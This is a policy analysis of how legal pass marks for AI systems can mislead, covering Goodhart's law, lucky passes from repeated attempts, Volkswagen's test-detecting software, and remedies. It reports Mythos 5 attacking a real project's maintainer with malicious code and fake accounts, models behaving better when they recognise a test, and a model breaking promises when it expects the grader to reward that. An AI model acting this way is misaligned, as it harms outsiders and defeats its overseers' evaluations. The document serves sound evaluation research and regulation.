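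### Questions for buyers and regulators

| Kind of tool | What a buyer should ask | What a regulator should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Classification questionnaire | Which version of the law does it use, and which answers decided the result? | Did the company describe its system accurately? |
| Governance platform | Can we see why each control counts towards each provision? | Does evidence collected for another law cover everything this one requires? |
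| Technical evaluation | Who chose the pass mark, and does the law contain it? | Did the company set and justify the pass mark before the test? |
| Outside assessment | How many clients fail, and does the assessor also advise them? | Who chose and paid the assessor, and what does the private report contain? |
| Public toolkit | Does it suit our kind of system and the law that applies to us? | Which available tests did the company leave out, and why? |

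## When passing the test stops showing that the risk is low

The developers of the CV program know its pass mark is 95%, so they keep whatever changes bring the program closer to it. Some of those changes also help real applicants, but others only improve the score.

Goodhart's law describes this problem. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the idea in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later. The usual version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on how the gap between the measure and the real goal varies. If very large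 gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can make the real result worse, while in milder cases it is merely useless.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified:

- **Regressional:** the measure and the goal are only loosely related. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone, an example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), will miss many of the best players.
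- **Extremal:** the relationship holds for ordinary values but changes at extreme ones.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal usually move together, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal.
- **Adversarial:** somebody games the measure.

An assessor with a test report usually can't tell which mechanism is at work. It is more practical to look for the symptoms of four common problems:

| Problem | Example for the CV program | How it shows |
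|---|---|---|
| The test never covered the risk | The test data contain no foreign diplomas | Complaints concern cases unlike any in the test |
| The proxy was weak from the start | Recruiters' marks stand in for performance at work | The score rises, but the people hired do no better |
| Selection favoured a lucky score | The company tests ten versions and reports the best result | The score drops as soon as someone repeats the test on new applications |
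| Someone or something adapted to the test | Developers tune the program to a test set they know | The score stays high on the familiar test and falls on a secret or disguised one |

A test can have gaps in coverage or rely on weak proxies before any provider optimizes for its score, so these problems aren't strictly cases of Goodhart's law. But optimizing for the score makes both worse, because the provider neglects whatever the test leaves out.

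### Gaps in coverage and weak proxies

Most published safety tests look for dangers that somebody has already described. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 test only predefined risks, for example with a fixed list of harmful requests. Two look for entirely unforeseen failures. Only 72 state which risks they leave out, although doing so takes almost no effort. Such a statement would also help readers of New York's bias audits, which don't have to cover age.

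The same review found that 166 benchmarks mainly or only report the share of answers that pass or fail. That share doesn't show how often people make each kind of request or how much harm an answer could do. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction for frequency:

estimated frequency of failures = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for abusive messages and 90% of requests for help with a poison. If one real request in 100 is for abuse and one in 100,000 is for poison, then in every million requests the model will write 100 abusive messages and help with a poison once. The refusal rates alone make poison look like the more frequent failure. Helping with a poison may still be the more serious failure, so a legal pass mark would have to account for severity as well as frequency.

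Using refusal rates as a proxy is also questionable, because it assumes that a model has one general tendency to decline harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a benchmark of such requests, and found that several underlying traits predicted models' responses far better than one did. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites research by Gringras in which results on one safety benchmark hardly generalised to others. If a law accepted any recognised safety benchmark, a provider could choose the one on which its model does best.

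A model's answers about its own conduct are an even weaker proxy for how it acts. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when the model attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

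*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A provider therefore can't use an agent's answers to questions about legal limits to show that it respects them.

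### How repeated attempts produce a pass

Suppose a law requires a system to handle at least 92% of cases correctly, and a provider's system really handles 90%. In a test with 200 cases, the system passes if it gets at least 184 right. The chance of that is:

sum from k = 184 to 200 of C(200, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.207

C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 200. The system has about one chance in five of passing by luck. If the provider may try m times with new cases and report only the best score, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.207)ᵐ:

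| Attempts | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 99% |

A test score can be inflated even when it is reported accurately and nobody intends to mislead. This can happen when a developer tests ten equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, or when an employer picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good products. In each case, the expected best score is about 93%, but a fresh test would probably give a result closer to 90%.

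The remedy is for the provider to declare the number of attempts in advance and report every result. If the provider had to combine ten tests into one result on 2,000 cases, its chance of reaching 92% would fall to about 0.1%. A regulator that wanted to accept the best of ten results could instead raise the pass mark to 94.5%, which would reduce the chance of a lucky pass to about 16%.

Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers to set their thresholds before testing, but it doesn't mention the number of attempts. An authority could ask the provider for a log of every run, including abandoned ones. This takes the provider very little effort, but the authority couldn't use the log to detect tests that were run without being recorded.

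### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

US law limits how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful pollutant, a car may emit, and laboratories checked this with a fixed driving procedure. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the procedure and turned the full emissions controls on only while it lasted, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The case covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016.

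Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the time the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the official notice of violation quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A fixed procedure made laboratory results comparable, but it also made the test easy to recognise. A stricter limit would not have helped, because the cars could have met it in the laboratory and exceeded it on the road.

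DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software after an independent analysis. Researchers at West Virginia University had measured the exhaust of cars on the road. On 25 September 2015, a week after its first notice to Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software. It would no longer rely only on laboratory tests, according to *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015), a summary by the trade association NACS. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

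The US Clean Air Act bans "defeat devices" separately from setting emission limits, so the EPA could act against the software itself, which Volkswagen's engineers had written to detect emissions tests. A similar ban would be harder to apply to a language model, because a model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone having planned it.

### Models that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often eight models would attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

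The newer Anthropic models appear to have improved greatly, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are safer or are better at spotting the test. If they improved partly because they spotted the test, they could attack more often in real use.

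In a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence in the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the same sentence hardly changed the rate, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single scenario, and peralice calls the work very tentative. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the US level within months.

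Recognizing a test can also lower a model's score. A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may attack because it assumes nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of the simulated exercises and stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one.

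A test result can therefore overstate or understate the risk, and raising the legal pass mark won't correct the error. A test report should state how often the model appeared to recognise the test and what it thought the test was for. If recognition is common, an authority should treat a pass as unproven until the provider has evidence from a more realistic test or from actual use. A failure deserves investigation whether or not recognition is common, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated when it attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even if the model has noted that its environment is simulated.

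### Training that teaches models to please the grader

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's work and training strengthens the behaviour that scored highly. A model can learn to do the task well or to produce whatever gets a high score. Both give the same results as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, so an ordinary test can't show which one the model has learned.

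Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They further trained copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, they described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

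| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. These versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe a product on sale. The trend still matters for legal tests because developers are using more reinforcement learning, and a company has a strong incentive to train a model on tasks that resemble an official test.

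If the law set a pass mark of 90% for honest behaviour, the late version could pass when its training documents described a grader that rewards honesty and fail badly when they described the opposite. A provider should at least disclose whether it used the official test, or a similar grader, in training. A stricter rule could require the model to pass under both descriptions, but this would be expensive to test, and outside testers could do so only if the developer let them retrain the model.

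### One correct answer or sixteen

Even without any adaptation, a model can score high and still behave unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times and estimated the chance that a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

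For one question, the chance that k runs drawn at random from n are all correct is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of correct runs. If a model answers correctly in five of six runs, its success rate on a single try is 83%, but the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct is only one in three. The estimate for a family is the product of the figures for its four questions.

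The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on one try. When all 16 tries at a question had to be correct, they averaged 86%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be correct. These figures don't predict error rates in ordinary use, because the test includes only questions that some model had got wrong.

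If errors had been random, a model that was right 97% of the time would have given 16 correct answers only about 61% of the time. The actual figure was much higher because the errors clustered on particular questions. Clustering matters for the CV program because an error rate of 3% could mean either that every qualified applicant runs a 3% risk of rejection each time they apply, or that the program always rejects the same 3% of qualified applicants. In the second case, the rejected applicants may share a characteristic that discrimination law protects. A single run can't distinguish between the two cases.

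A legal pass mark should state how many runs it covers. Article 15(1) requires consistent performance, which arguably includes consistency between runs. If so, a score from one run is evidence for only part of that duty.

### Remedies and what they cost

Keeping test questions secret or replacing them regularly makes it harder to prepare for particular questions. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. But outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues reviewed their own questions, they removed 115 of 251 question families because of problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers. A provider that failed an unreviewed secret test would have good reason to object, so an official test would need independent reviewers and a way to appeal. Replacing the questions every year also makes scores harder to compare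 over time, unless some questions stay the same.

Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent a model from recognising its general style. AISI has built test settings that imitate the inside of an AI company and substantially reduce how often models consider that they may be in a test. But it later found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to.

**Outside testers** have less reason to look for a flattering result, especially if the company being tested doesn't choose or pay them. In the Volkswagen case, researchers could measure an ordinary car without the maker's help. The public can similarly test a chatbot, but not a program that screens CVs on an employer's computers. Real conversations are even harder to get. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratories usually can't share private conversations with outsiders, so the most informative data often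 stay with the developer. Giving a few testers supervised access would help, but it would somewhat reduce users' privacy and the testers' independence.

**Varied repeats** of a test expose unstable behaviour and lucky answers. They are easy to automate, though running 544 questions six times means generating and grading 3,264 answers. The maker of the CV program could submit the same application several times with the paragraphs reordered or the wording changed slightly. Experts still have to confirm that these changes don't alter how qualified the applicant is.

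Field monitoring finds failures that no test anticipated, but only after the system has started to affect people. It also misses harms that nobody notices. A wrongly rejected applicant rarely learns of the mistake, and the employer never sees how well that person would have worked. One way to find such mistakes is to send recruiters a random 2% of the rejected applications without marking them as rejected. If the program rejects 10,000 people a year and recruiters find 6 qualified applicants among the 200 they check, it probably misses about 300 a year. The true number could be from about 110 to 640, so a check this small gives only a rough estimate.

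Incidents can also supply new tests. OpenAI paused internal use of one model after incidents and turned the observed failures into tests. It reports that improving results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Another OpenAI method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replays real conversations with a new model before release. Such tests are realistic because they start from what users did, but they may miss uses that only a more capable model would attract.

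### Do better scores mean fewer incidents?

No published study appears to have compared companies' compliance scores under an AI law with the incidents their systems later caused. For the AI Act's high-risk duties, the data don't exist because the duties don't apply yet. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with real use is one of the closest substitutes. It covers six models from one developer and measures behaviour in comparable situations, not legal compliance or harm.

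The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

A proper study would record the scores of many systems before release and then count incidents per use. If high-scoring systems cause one serious incident per 100,000 uses and low-scoring systems cause two, researchers would need about 2.3 million uses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

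Companies would also have to report incidents in the same way, because a company with good monitoring finds more of its own failures and can look more dangerous than a careless competitor. If the law keeps systems with the worst scores off the market, nobody can observe how much harm they would have done. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Authorities could make those reports far more useful by linking each one to the system's version, test scores and number of uses.

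### The case for imperfect metrics

One could conclude that legislators should avoid pass marks, because a pass can give false assurance. This is especially likely if providers write the questions themselves, as in China, or if every model gets full marks, as on COMPL-AI's privacy test. Companies may also stop looking for problems once they have passed.

But without metrics, companies can demonstrate compliance only with paperwork and assertions. The maker of the CV program would only have to show that it had a policy on accuracy and staff responsible for it. An applicant or an authority could hardly prove that the program was bad, because nobody would have defined "good". Volkswagen's deception could be proved because the law set a numerical limit, and road measurements showed that the cars exceeded it many times over.

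Imperfect tests can also find real faults. An attack rate of 60% in AISI's simulation is strong evidence of a problem with Mythos 5, even though the simulation can't establish that Claude Opus 5.5 is safe. A regulator can block or restrict a product because it failed such a test, while asking for more evidence before trusting a pass.

A regulator can also tighten a known standard. If requiring 92% on one try turns out to let unreliable systems through, the regulator can require 92% on four tries out of four, add cases from recent incidents, or move part of the test into real use. Companies need notice of such changes, and changing the standard too often makes planning difficult. Reviewing it on a fixed schedule, such as every two years, would give companies time to prepare and oblige the regulator to check whether the old pass mark had prevented any harm.
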